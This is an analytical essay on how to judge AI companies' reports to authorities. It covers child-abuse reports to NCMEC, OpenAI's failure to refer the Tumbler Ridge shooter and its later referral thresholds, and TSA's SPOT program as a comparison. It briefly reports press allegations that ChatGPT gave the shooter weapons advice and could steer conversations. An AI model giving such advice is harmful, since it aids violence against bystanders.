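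NCMEC can't investigate anyone, so the police decide what to do next. They often need more records from the company, and a vague report may not persuade a judge to grant access. Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, told the Senate that police had this trouble when its software estimated that a self-declared adult was a child, because Meta hadn't explained the estimate well enough in its reports.

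### What the companies' totals count

OpenAI filed 126,597 reports from January to June 2026, covering 126,226 pieces of content, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. Anthropic filed 15,079 reports in the same period. It attributes 12,614 of them to hash matching, 2,018 to a classifier that looks for new abuse material, and 193 to other concerns such as grooming, trafficking or imminent risk to a child. These add up to 14,825, and Anthropic doesn't account for the other 254.

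Hash matching finds copies of files that someone has already catalogued. The strictest kind recognizes only identical files, while more tolerant kinds can match cropped or resized pictures. Neither can detect a new image or analyze a conversation. Police can also learn little from a match about whether a child is in danger now, because the same pictures can circulate for decades. The user may be abusing another child or may only have collected old images.

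A classifier can find newly made images, so it is more useful for stopping ongoing abuse. It is also more likely to be wrong, because it judges what an image looks like instead of comparing it with a confirmed one. Neither method would catch someone who asks a chatbot how to win a child's trust. Anthropic's 193 other reports cover such cases. The low number could mean that these conversations are rare or that Anthropic misses most of them.

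OpenAI's total is about eight times Anthropic's, but the difference doesn't show which service has more abuse or which company is better at finding it. OpenAI says it may file several reports about the same user or file, and that it counts the supplemental reports it sends in egregious cases. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* says the company reports requests for abuse material as well as uploads. Anthropic describes its detection mainly in terms of uploads to its own services and doesn't say how it counts repeat offenders. Neither company gives a rate per user.

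A single company's totals are also hard to compare over time. OpenAI filed 947 reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, according to *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. Better detection, new features or fuller reporting probably explain much of the increase, since the number of offenders using ChatGPT is unlikely to have grown 79-fold in a year. NCMEC's *Data Insights* page warns against using its counts to measure how common a crime is or how many children were abused.

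### How many reports police can use

NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025. It classed more than 18.8 million as referrals, meaning the company had supplied enough information for police, and more than 4.5 million as informational, meaning the information was insufficient or the image was viral and already known. The two counts add up to more than 21.3 million, probably because NCMEC can send one report to several agencies. About 80% of what NCMEC sent out was therefore usable by its own standard.

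The equivalent share in 2023 was about half, based on the counts in NCMEC's *CY 2023 Report to the Committees on Appropriations* (2024). Between 2023 and 2025, reports fell by 41%, from 36.2 million to 21.3 million, but the number that NCMEC considered usable barely changed, from 18.4 million to 18.8 million. The comparison is rough because NCMEC has reworded its categories. Still, it suggests that most of the reports that disappeared had been of little use to police, so the fall in volume doesn't show that the system was failing. The total fell partly because Meta began grouping copies of viral images into single reports.

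Police judge the reports more harshly than NCMEC does. The Washington Times (2026) reported that police closed 28% of Facebook reports and 36% of Instagram reports because they had too little information to open an investigation. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026), police rated as unusable more than 80% of the Snapchat reports on which they gave feedback. But police give feedback on few reports, and those may not be typical.

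### Amazon's false alarms and other reports from AI companies

In July 2025, the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, and described a flood of AI-generated abuse images. Amazon had filed 380,000 of the reports. In January 2026, after a Bloomberg investigation, Pfefferkorn pointed out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated images. Amazon had been scanning public web data for known abuse images before training its models on it. NCMEC's form had a single "Generative AI" checkbox, which companies used for anything from a generated image to an old photograph in a training set.

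Most of the matches were also wrong. Amazon (2026) told the Senate that human reviewers had confirmed only 4,376 of the 1,098,047 cases it reported in 2025, a precision of 0.4%. It withdrew the rest. Amazon's false alarms therefore made up about one in 20 of the reports NCMEC received that year.

Amazon had deliberately used a loose threshold for matches. That made sense for cleaning training data, where throwing out a harmless picture does almost no harm, but not for deciding what to send to police. The mistake also shows that hash matching isn't always precise. Anthropic's 12,614 matches may be far more accurate than Amazon's, but someone would have to check a sample to find out.

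Other AI companies sent reports that may have been correct but were hard to use. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, filed more than 135,000 reports in 2025, and over 90% were at first unusable because they contained so little about the user. According to the Senate committee, xAI resubmitted the reports with more detail only after NCMEC raised the problem with X Corp. Fernández (2026), writing for xAI, says the company resubmitted reports on 28,255 users and that every report from 2026 includes the additional data. If those users account for nearly all of the 2025 reports, xAI had filed almost five reports per user.

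NCMEC also publishes a list of companies that filed at least 100 reports in 2025 and left out adequate location information in more than half of them. It includes xAI, Amazon AI Services, Invoke AI and Character Technologies, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Their absence is a point in their favor, though a company can stay off the list while leaving out adequate location information in up to half of its reports.

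How AI was involved is also often unclear. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) sorts about 330,000 AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon. Around 145,000 were about users who altered abuse files with AI, and just over 7,000 were about users who generated or possessed AI-made abuse material. Another 133,000, or 40% of the total, didn't contain enough information to tell what the AI had done.

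### Why police struggle to sort the reports

Better data from companies would solve only part of the problem. *Perspectives from Platforms, NCMEC, and Law Enforcement on the CyberTipline* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford Internet Observatory study, drew on interviews with 66 people at platforms, NCMEC, police agencies and civil society groups. In Lawfare, the researchers described officers who, because the reports look too much alike, spend time on some that turn out to be unimportant and overlook others that seem minor but could reveal ongoing abuse.

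The police act as another stage of review, so every abuser they overlook lowers the recall of the whole system. A company that sends more reports may detect more abusers, but the police may then find fewer because they have more to read.

The Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* names three causes of the CyberTipline's problems: poor reports from platforms, slow technical improvement at NCMEC, and legal limits on what NCMEC and police can do. According to Ortutay and O'Brien's *Report urges fixes to online child exploitation CyberTipline*, the study called the CyberTipline "enormously valuable" and found that its core problems went beyond volume. Meta says in its letter that a coding error at NCMEC sent low-priority reports straight to the task forces, and that fixing it cut the number of reports without abuse imagery that they received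 by about 45%. Meta was answering criticism from NCMEC and had reason to share the blame, but if the figure is right, a single software fix spared the police a great deal of work.

### What police report back

NCMEC cannot make police say what became of a report. In written answers to the Senate, *Question for the Record from Senator Sheldon Whitehouse* (2023), NCMEC's president, Michelle DeLaune, gave the results known at the time for the 29.3 million reports of 2021. Police had given feedback on 262,654 of them (0.9%), listing 12,847 as arrests, 61 as convictions, 47,570 as ongoing investigations and 202,108 as closed.

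An arrest is recorded for 5% of the reports with feedback and 0.04% of all reports. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often a report leads to an arrest, because nobody knows how the reports without feedback differ from those with it. Successful appeals are a poor measure of the error rate of bans for much the same reason. Some of the closed cases were unfounded, some involved images that children had made of themselves, and in others the company had already deleted the data that police needed.

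However, NCMEC's 2023 figures show that the US task forces give feedback far more often than anyone else.

| Recipient | Reports made available, 2023 | Instances of feedback | Feedback per 100 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| US task forces | 908,762 | 312,343 | 34 |
| US federal agencies | 2,106,300 | 465 | 0.02 |
| US local police | 1,978 | 27 | 1.4 |
| Police abroad | 33,504,858 | 76,683 | 0.2 |

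A company or regulator that wants to know what reports achieve could therefore start with those sent to the task forces, because much of the information already exists there.

### Why the number of reports grows

US law allows fines for a company that knowingly fails to report. A company that sends a wrong, duplicate or useless report faces no comparable penalty, and other people do most of the sorting. Amazon believed it had over-reported to avoid missing anything, which is a natural response to those rules. High report counts can also make a company look good. Meta told the Senate that it reports more than any of its peers and that NCMEC regards Meta's figures as a sign of investment in detection.

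A change in the law can greatly increase the number of reports without any change in the amount of crime. Platforms filed 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023, when reporting it was voluntary, and 105,877 in 2025, after the REPORT Act made it mandatory. NCMEC says the new total gives a more realistic picture of a crime that companies used to leave unreported. That's plausible, but NCMEC also complained about the quality of nearly 1.2 million reports on enticement and trafficking that Meta sent in 2025.

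Public criticism can change the incentive. Senator Chuck Grassley opened an inquiry into eight companies in April 2026. By August, NCMEC found that all eight had significantly improved their reporting, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). Amazon had added human review, and xAI had begun to include in its reports the prompts users wrote to generate images. The summary gives no new figure for the share of reports that police can use.

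### The value of a single report

A program that produced thousands of useless reports could easily be worth running if it also produced one like a report from February 2026. NCMEC received images showing the sexual abuse of an infant boy, which its staff judged to be newly made. Data embedded in the files led them to a possible address in Louisiana. Within five hours of receiving the referral, state investigators had identified the infant and the police had arrested the offender.

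DeLaune said that prosecutors often bring charges years after a report, when police are less likely to tell NCMEC about the charges. The 61 convictions for 2021 were therefore an early and incomplete count. New material also helps with later cases, because NCMEC's staff label it so that the system can recognize copies automatically.

These are good reasons for companies to report abuse, and not to dismiss a program because its early conviction rate is low. They are weaker reasons to send reports that lack useful information. The Louisiana case depended on the image files and their data, while Amazon's reports identified neither a suspect nor a location. If officers have time for only some of their cases, a million reports like Amazon's could delay the one about the infant. NCMEC tries to prevent this by flagging urgent reports, and it escalated more than 53,000 in 2025, but it can do so only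 when a report contains a sign of urgency.

### Banks' suspicious activity reports

Banks have a similar duty to report suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which gives investigators access to the reports. For *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies, and more than 72% said they had used Bank Secrecy Act reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. According to American Banker's *Law enforcement needs better access to BSA reports, watchdog says*, 59% had used the data to start or assist new investigations.

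This is decent evidence that the reports help, and a regulator could ask officers who receive reports from AI companies the same questions. But the survey measured the share of investigators who used reports, not the share of reports that anyone used. If 100 investigators each used ten reports from a database of a million, all of them could say they had used reports, even though 99.9% of the reports went unused.

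GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies usually don't track how useful banks' reports are, so FinCEN can't tell banks which kinds to send more of. Similarly, an AI company that never hears from the police about its reports can't tell which ones are useful when it sets its classifier's threshold.

### Following a report to its result

NCMEC's feedback form already asks police whether they made an arrest, whether they identified a child, why they closed a case and whether the information was useful. A regulator could randomly sample 1,000 reports that US police received from one company's detections and pay the agencies to answer those questions for every report. That would be much less work than collecting feedback on millions of reports, and it would avoid the bias of relying on whoever chooses to respond.

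The sample would show the share of reports that police considered actionable and the share they investigated. The share investigated depends on police budgets as well as the company's work, so companies would be compared most fairly using reports handled by the same task force. The sample would also show how many children were identified, provided that the regulator counted each child once and noted whether police already knew about the case. Otherwise, several companies could take credit for identifying the same child.

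Time matters just as much when abuse is continuing. NCMEC publishes the average time platforms take to remove material after it notifies them, which was 2.6 days in 2025. A more useful measure for the child would be the time from when the company detects the material to when police reach the child, with separate figures for the company, NCMEC and the police to show where delays occur.

The regulator should keep following the sample for several years and count hash matches, classifier detections and other reports separately. If classifier reports led police to ten times as many children per thousand reports as hash matches did, Anthropic's 2,018 classifier reports would have led them to more children than its 12,614 hash matches. The regulator should also publish the number of children identified beside the actionable share, because a company could raise that share by holding back doubtful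 reports, including some that might have led police to a child.

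## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and OpenAI's referrals to police

US law specifies when companies must report child sexual abuse, but OpenAI decides for itself when to tell the police that a user may be violent. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a user but decided not to contact the police. In February 2026, that user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

The best source on what OpenAI did is a letter that its vice president of global policy sent to Canada's AI minister 16 days after the attack (O’Leary, 2026). She wrote it under political pressure and gave only the company's side, but several of her admissions are unflattering to OpenAI.

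### From the first flag to the attack

OpenAI's software detected the account and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They found a violation, and OpenAI closed the account. The company did not tell the police because, according to O'Leary, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

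The user also had a second ChatGPT account, which was missed by the OpenAI system meant to recognize people banned for violence when they open new accounts. The attack took place on February 10, 2026 (Ali, *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). The 18-year-old shooter killed eight people, including five students, and then herself (The Canadian Press, *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). OpenAI discovered the second account only after the shooter's name became public, and then gave it to the police.

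O'Leary did not say when the shooter opened the second account or what she used it for. Most of what the public has since heard about the account is unproven. In September 2026, the magazine Mother Jones alleged that she had violent conversations with ChatGPT on that account, but did not describe its sources. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) described further press allegations in November about the months before the attack.

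The British Columbia government, survivors and witnesses are suing OpenAI for negligence. The province alleges that the company failed to warn police after flagging the conversations, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). OpenAI doesn't dispute that it gave no warning, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", as quoted in Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*.

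### Which stages failed

| Stage | What happened | How OpenAI's statistics would record it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated detection | The software flagged the first account | A correct flag |
| Human review | Reviewers confirmed a violation | A correct decision |
| Enforcement | OpenAI closed the account | One more ban |
| Referral | OpenAI judged the case to be below its threshold | No entry |
| Detection of returning users | The system missed the second account | No entry |

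This case would have looked like a success on every usual output measure. The number of bans rose by one, and precision and recall both rose very slightly because the company had caught a real violator. OpenAI had also acted about eight months before the attack. The second account would not have lowered any of these figures, since nobody at the company knew about it.

An audit of the reviewers might also have found nothing wrong. If the conversations contained no sign of an attack planned for the near future, the reviewers applied the rule correctly, and the rule was the problem. Outsiders can't check this without reading the conversations, which the lawsuits may make public.

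OpenAI's handling of the second account is harder to excuse. If the press allegations are accurate, its ordinary detection, which worked on the first account, should have flagged the second even without recognizing its owner. O'Leary promised better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the thresholds at which the software flags potential violence.

Ban evasion also makes the reviewers' job harder. They judge a flagged conversation partly by the user's earlier behavior, and a new account has no history, so a banned user who returns unnoticed will look less alarming than they would have on the old account. This is a reason to consider restricting some accounts instead of closing them, so that the company can keep watching people it is worried about. But it would be hard to defend leaving even a restricted version of ChatGPT available to someone who might be planning a murder.

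Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The police would have had about eight months to act, but they might have found no legal grounds to do so, or visited once and closed the file. OpenAI removed a chance to prevent the shooting when it failed to refer the account, but there is no good way to tell how large that chance was.

### The new threshold

Under OpenAI's earlier rule, as Gizmodo described it, a reviewer could report a user who posed an imminent threat to others. The current rule still requires an imminent and credible risk, but OpenAI can now find one even if the user never discusses the target, means and timing. Mental health and behavioral experts also help assess difficult cases.

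O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 to police if it discovered the account today. She wrote that the company had started working with experts on the criteria "several months ago", so it had probably begun to loosen them before the attack. If the new criteria were in place by then, OpenAI might have referred the account before the attack if it had reviewed the accounts it banned under the old criteria. O'Leary did not say whether OpenAI did such a review before or after the attack.

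Any company that lowers its threshold should review again the cases that fell just short of the old one. The software has already found these people and staff have already read their conversations, so a second review takes little work. Older cases will be less useful, because people move and a threat from two years ago may have passed.

### Replaying old cases

When OpenAI said it would now refer the account to police, it was reporting the result of a replay test, in which a company applies a new rule to old cases to see which decisions change. But OpenAI reported only one case, which it chose because it ended in a massacre. A rule that referred every banned user to police would pass the same test.

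Hindsight is another problem. A reviewer who knows that the user later killed eight people will find the old conversations more frightening than someone who read them in June 2025. O'Leary also promised to keep strengthening the criteria based on the Tumbler Ridge case. Later versions are therefore certain to catch that case, which won't show whether they would catch a new one.

A useful replay would cover every account that OpenAI banned for violence over, say, two years, or a large random sample of them. Reviewers who don't know what happened to the users would apply both the old rule and the new one to each case. The number of additional referrals would show how much work the new rule would add for police and how many more people they might visit. Giving some cases to two reviewers would show how often a referral depends on who reviews the case.

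The next step would be to find out what the users did later. The people OpenAI banned but never referred are especially informative, because their cases show what happens without a referral. If OpenAI would have referred 500 of them under the new rule, and five of those 500 later committed serious violence, 1% of the additional referrals would have concerned someone dangerous. Checking this would require matching users to criminal records, which is itself an intrusion. An independent body could do the matching and give OpenAI only the totals. The 1% would be a low estimate, because some users couldn't be identified and police never learn of some violence.

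Replaying bans can't reveal people whom the software never flagged. To find them, OpenAI could search for the attacker's accounts after every mass killing in a country where it operates, as it searched for the Tumbler Ridge shooter's other accounts once it had a name. It could then publish how many of the attackers had used ChatGPT, how many of those it had flagged and how many it had referred to police. There would be few cases each year, but OpenAI would not choose which ones to count, and they would give some idea of recall, meaning the share of these users that its monitoring catches.

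### More than 200 referrals in three months

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, or slightly over two a day. It said these referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*).

As Rijo points out, OpenAI gave no figure for any earlier quarter. Readers therefore can't tell whether the looser criteria doubled the number of referrals or barely changed it. OpenAI also didn't say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many led to arrests or charges, or how many users and conversations they came from.

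OpenAI now has strong reasons to refer more people to police, whether or not doing so helps. If it misses an attacker, a provincial government and survivors can sue it, while a mistaken referral harms someone who may never learn why the police came. Amazon's false alarms about child abuse images came from a similar imbalance. A rise in referrals would therefore be weak evidence that OpenAI had become better at recognizing danger.

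OpenAI linked to two news reports to support its claim about disrupted plots. One concerns a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida, probably the same case that Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* describes. In that case, a 25-year-old told ChatGPT in March that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. Police arrested him after OpenAI reported him, and he received eight years of probation and two years of electronic monitoring. The specific victim, the deadline and the court's ruling are decent evidence that the referral was justified, although the sentence doesn't establish that he would have killed her.

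The other report is about an arrest in Brazil on June 19, before the third quarter began, so that case can't be one of the 200 referrals OpenAI was praising. The Florida referral may also predate the quarter if OpenAI reported the March conversation promptly, though the BBC dates the referral to August.

### The arrest in Brazil

A 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo exchanged messages with ChatGPT for almost two months. Police say he described plans to kill his eight-year-old son, attack other people and then take his own life. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. According to BBC News Mundo's *Peligrosa consulta hecha a Chatgpt provocó que la Policía lo detuviera* (2026), the Ministry of Justice passed the case to the state police, who arrested the man three days later because they believed he meant to kill the boy before June 20.

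The police found four bottles of unidentified substances and a knotted rope at his property. The rope might support the suicide plan, but the police were still waiting for forensic tests on what they had seized, and they didn't know whether he had contacted a hired killer, as he had apparently told ChatGPT. Brenno Andrade, who leads the state's cybercrime police, therefore went too far when he said the search had corroborated everything the platform provided.

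The man denies intending to harm his son, and his lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot. He spent 54 days in custody before the authorities released him on August 13 because of delays in the investigation. By mid-September, they had not charged him. He was under electronic monitoring and could not contact the boy or the boy's mother.

OECD's *ChatGPT Alerts Authorities to Suspected Child Harm Plot in Brazil* (2026), a machine-written summary in a database of AI incidents, credits the referral with the "prevention of potential harm". The threat had a deadline and an identifiable victim, which made it one of the more worrying kinds, and OpenAI could hardly have ignored it. The referral may have prevented harm, but the boy's safety after the arrest doesn't prove that it did. The police may have saved his life, or they may have jailed a lonely and angry man for almost two months over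 things he typed but would never have done.

The forensic results could make one of these stories much more likely. If the bottles contained poison and the man had tried to hire a killer, few people would doubt that he was dangerous. Most referrals will probably never produce such clear evidence, because the police arrive before the person has done much. Brazilian law reflects the same difficulty, since it normally doesn't treat a crime as committed until someone begins to carry it out.

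OpenAI also withheld ChatGPT's replies, so investigators received only the man's messages, according to InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), which carries the BBC's report in Ukrainian. Maíra Fernandes, a criminal lawyer, told the BBC that the whole exchange is needed to see whether the chatbot steered the conversation. If someone wrote something horrible after ChatGPT invited them to continue a story, their words alone would mislead the police. OpenAI didn't explain to the BBC why it had withheld the replies. Including them in every referral would be easy and would reduce mistakes, although it could also embarrass the company.

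### What a lower threshold costs

Attackers are so rare that most people a company refers to police will probably not be attackers, even after careful review. In an invented example, 2,000 users a year reach OpenAI's deeper investigation, and 20 of them would attack someone if nobody intervened. Under a strict rule, the company would refer only users who discuss a target, a means and a time. Under a looser rule, it would also refer users whose conversations suggest a serious risk without those details.

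| Rule | People referred | Would-be attackers referred | Other people referred | Additional referrals per additional attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | 8 | 92 | – |
| Looser | 600 | 14 | 586 | 83 |
| Refer all 2,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 1,980 | 233 |

The looser rule finds six more attackers than the strict one, but it also sends police to 494 more people who would not have hurt anyone. Its overall precision is 2.3%, but only 1.2% of the additional referrals concern an attacker. A regulator deciding whether to lower the threshold should use the 1.2% figure, because the overall figure includes the strict rule's 100 referrals, which already contain the clearest cases, and so makes the change look better than it is.

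Police may also fail to stop an attacker whom OpenAI refers to them. If they prevent a third of the referred attacks, the looser rule prevents two more attacks a year and requires 250 more referrals for each additional attack prevented.

Whether that is worth it depends on what the police do. If an officer spends half an hour talking to each person and finds help for those who need it, 250 visits seem worth making to prevent a murder, and even more so to prevent a school shooting. If all 500 additional people spend 54 days in custody, as the Brazilian farmer did, that adds up to about 74 years. OpenAI doesn't control how police respond, but it can say in a referral how confident it is and what it doesn't know.

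Some responses don't involve the police. Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates their child's account over violence (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). It also plans to let ChatGPT end conversations in which someone fixates on violence, and to pause accounts when this happens repeatedly. The Tumbler Ridge shooter was 18 at the time of the attack, so she may have been a minor when OpenAI banned her, but parental alerts did not yet exist. A mistaken warning to a parent does much less harm than a mistaken police visit. It could still be dangerous in a violent home, and it would be a poor substitute for a referral when an attack seems close.

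### Public safety and privacy

The public-safety argument is strongest when the company is the only one that has seen a warning. A user may tell ChatGPT things they hide from family, teachers and doctors, and if OpenAI stays silent, nobody else can act. Patricia Peck, a Brazilian specialist in digital law, told the BBC that a company has an ethical duty to act, and sometimes a legal one, when there is a specific victim, an available means and an immediate risk. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, has called for strict, mandatory regulation. She has also asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

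Sharma's demand for outside rules is reasonable even if OpenAI's current threshold is good, because companies can currently change their thresholds whenever they like. The public may not learn of a change until after someone has died.

Critics of lower thresholds worry about the other users whose conversations the company reads. People use chatbots to write crime novels and to vent about former partners, and some ask for help with violent thoughts that frighten them. Fernandes warned that if the police routinely opened investigations based only on an AI system's assessment, they could investigate anyone because of how the system had interpreted their words. Human review reduces this danger, but a reviewer still sees only text. If users come to expect that they will be reported to the police, those who want help may stop asking for it, and those who are planning violence may use a service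 that doesn't monitor them. In both cases OpenAI would lose warnings that it now receives.

A police visit can also be dangerous. One of the Brazilian farmer's messages described provoking officers into killing him. For someone in that state, sending armed police could cause the death the referral was supposed to prevent.

The privacy argument is weaker when a trained reviewer has found an identifiable victim and a date. Peck and Fernandes, who both worry about excessive surveillance, seem to accept that such cases can justify telling the authorities. The dispute is mainly over users like the one OpenAI banned in June 2025, whose conversations broke the rules but contained no plan that met the old threshold for referral. OpenAI's looser criteria are probably an improvement for these cases, because a massacre is so much worse than an unnecessary police visit. But this depends on how many more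 people OpenAI refers under the new criteria and how police treat them, and OpenAI hasn't published information on either.

### The promised Community Safety Report

OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027 with a report on July to December 2026. It will cover violence prevention and the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, with anonymized examples and what the company calls "relevant data". OpenAI hasn't said which figures that includes. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the October announcement also gave no number for accounts banned or paused, or for chats ended.

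The first edition will cover only a period in which the looser criteria already applied. Unless OpenAI adds figures from 2025, readers still won't be able to see what effect the change had. The company could fill this gap by publishing a replay of its old bans, along with the number of cases that reached deeper investigation in each period and the share it referred. It could also report how many users banned for violence it later caught on another account, and how long that took. That count would be a minimum, because it would leave out returning users whom OpenAI never caught, but a long average delay would still be a warning sign.

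The results of referrals will be harder to obtain, because they depend on the police, but OpenAI's own records contain a partial indicator. Investigators who take a referral seriously will often need more data about the user and will have to ask OpenAI for it. OpenAI already counts government requests for user data, and from January to June 2026 it received 146 requests for the content of users' accounts and 28 emergency requests. It could match these requests to its referrals and publish the share of referrals that led to one. This share would understate how often police took referrals seriously, because they can act without asking for more data. But if only five of 200 referrals led to a request, OpenAI would have a good reason to ask the police what they did about the other 195.

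## Behavior detection at US airports

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs checkpoints at US airports, once had a program much like the safety monitoring AI companies do now, called Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT). Officers watched huge numbers of people for signs that a few of them meant harm, looked more closely at some and referred a smaller number to the police. TSA compared the people its officers picked out with people chosen at random, which an AI company could do too. The comparison had serious flaws, but the auditors who found them explained how to do it better.

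### From a nervous passenger to an arrest

TSA first tried behavior detection in 2003 and made it a national program, called SPOT, in fiscal year 2007. By 2012, SPOT had about 3,000 officers at 176 airports and had cost about $900 million, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013), an audit for Congress.

The officers worked in pairs beside the checkpoint line. They chatted briefly with passengers and gave them points for signs of stress, fear or deception from a list of 94 indicators. TSA estimated that an officer needed less than 30 seconds to assess an average passenger. Anyone who reached a set number of points got a pat-down, a bag search and a casual conversation, which took about 13 minutes. The officers called the police if they found something like a forged passport or if the passenger then reached a higher threshold. The police could question the passenger, check for warrants,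 make an arrest or do nothing.

TSA had little evidence that behavior detection worked when it expanded its program, SPOT. It judged its early trials successful partly because airports found SPOT easy to adopt. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2010), an audit of the program, pointed out that TSA could have compared the results with those of random searches at the same airports but hadn't.

### What the arrests were for

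From October 2011 to September 2012, TSA recorded 37,370 cases in which officers picked someone out for extra screening. They referred 2,214 of these to the police, who made 199 arrests. These figures come from *Transportation Security Administration's Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques* (2013), an audit by the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department. About 657 million passengers went through US airports that year, nearly all of them at airports with SPOT.

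GAO published a full breakdown of the 1,083 arrests between May 2004 and August 2008. The reasons for the arrests included outstanding warrants, suspected drugs and immigration status.

| Recorded reason | Arrests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Being in the country illegally | 427 | 39% |
| Outstanding warrant | 209 | 19% |
| Forged documents | 166 | 15% |
| Suspected drugs | 125 | 12% |
| Undeclared currency or suspect documents | 12 | 1% |
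| Other, or no reason recorded | 144 | 13% |

TSA officials did not identify a direct link to terrorism or a threat to aviation in any of these cases. They also did not know whether SPOT had ever led to the arrest of a terrorist. TSA later said that air marshals had forwarded 50 to 60 cases to other agencies to check for ties to terrorism. It could not document that number, and it rarely, if ever, heard what those agencies found.

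Some of these arrests may have been valuable in themselves. But a man with an outstanding warrant has an obvious reason to look nervous near the police, and catching him doesn't show that a hijacker would look nervous too. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, made this objection in 2008 to research that treated success in finding drug smugglers or wanted people as success in finding terrorists.

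The arrest figures also lack a baseline. In fiscal year 2012, police arrested about one in 188 of the passengers TSA officers had picked out. If searches and checks of ordinary travelers would also have found drugs, a warrant or an immigration problem for one in 188, TSA could have picked passengers at random and produced just as many arrests.

Even the counts of police referrals are doubtful. The inspector general's figure of 2,214 covers all SPOT airports for one year, while GAO counted about 8,700 over two years at only 49 airports, or roughly twice as many per year. Neither audit explains the difference, but months after giving the inspector general's auditors an earlier version of the database, TSA staff told them they had corrected errors in how it recorded police involvement.

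GAO found a little evidence about the people SPOT was meant to catch. Travel and court records showed that at least 16 people allegedly involved in terrorist plots had passed through SPOT airports at least 23 times. One of them flew from Newark in August 2008 to get terrorist training in Pakistan. These trips aren't a clean test of recall, since officers did not watch every checkpoint and someone traveling to a training camp has less to fear from a search than someone carrying a bomb. The trips could still have been informative because many checkpoints had cameras, and GAO recommended that TSA look into using the video to see whether known plotters had shown any of the signs on its list.

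### The comparison with random selection

In 2007, DHS hired a contractor to test whether SPOT picked out the right people. From December 2009 to October 2010, officers at 43 airports gave the extra screening to 23,265 passengers chosen for their behavior and 71,589 whom they were supposed to choose at random. Terrorists are so rare that the contractor could not expect to find any in either group, so it used proxy outcomes instead. Passengers counted as "high-risk" if they had forged documents, had a seriously prohibited or illegal item, or were under arrest by the end of the process.

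The contractor reported in 2011 that SPOT was between 4 and 52 times as likely as random selection to identify a high-risk passenger, depending on the outcome measured. A DHS official told Congress that the program was nine times as likely to do so.

This was a much better approach than counting arrests, but SPOT's advantage depended heavily on including arrests. When the contractor counted only forged documents and prohibited items, SPOT was just slightly more likely than random selection to find them.

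The points system skewed the comparison of arrests in SPOT's favor. Passengers whom officers chose for their behavior had already reached the first points threshold when the extra screening began. Most randomly chosen passengers began with no points or very few, but both groups needed the same total before officers called the police. Randomly chosen passengers were therefore much less likely to meet a police officer, and only the police could discover a warrant or make an arrest.

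In an invented example, one group of 100,000 passengers is selected by behavior and another of the same size at random. Each group includes 400 people with outstanding warrants. Officers call the police for 10% of the behavior group and 0.5% of the random group, whether or not the passengers are wanted, and the police check everyone they meet for warrants. They arrest 40 people in the behavior group and two in the random group. Behavior-based selection looks 20 times better than random selection, even though both groups contain the same number of wanted people.

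The recorded reasons for arrest fit this explanation. All the arrests in the random group involved forged documents or illegal items, which the screening itself could reveal. Most arrests in the SPOT group were for other reasons, such as warrants, drunkenness and disorderly conduct.

### Other flaws in the study

The officers also knew why they were screening each passenger. An officer who believed in SPOT might have searched suspicious passengers more thoroughly than randomly chosen ones, and found more on them for that reason. The contractor trained officers to treat both groups alike but couldn't ensure that they did.

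The two groups also traveled at different times. TSA started with 24 airports, then added one in March 2010 and another 18 in July because it had too few randomly selected passengers. As a result, it collected 61% of the random group's data between July and September, compared with 33% of the SPOT group's. If summer crowds include more families on vacation and fewer smugglers, random selection would look worse for reasons unrelated to the officers' skill.

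Some of the selection was not random. At one airport, officers called out numbers that came to mind, such as "seven", and stopped the seventh passenger. Officials at several airports excluded types of passengers whom they thought it unreasonable to search. GAO thought these passengers were potentially lower-risk. Leaving them out would make the random group look more dangerous, which may have hurt SPOT's results. The contractor visited only 17 of the 43 airports to check, nine of them in the last two months, when it was too late to fix much.

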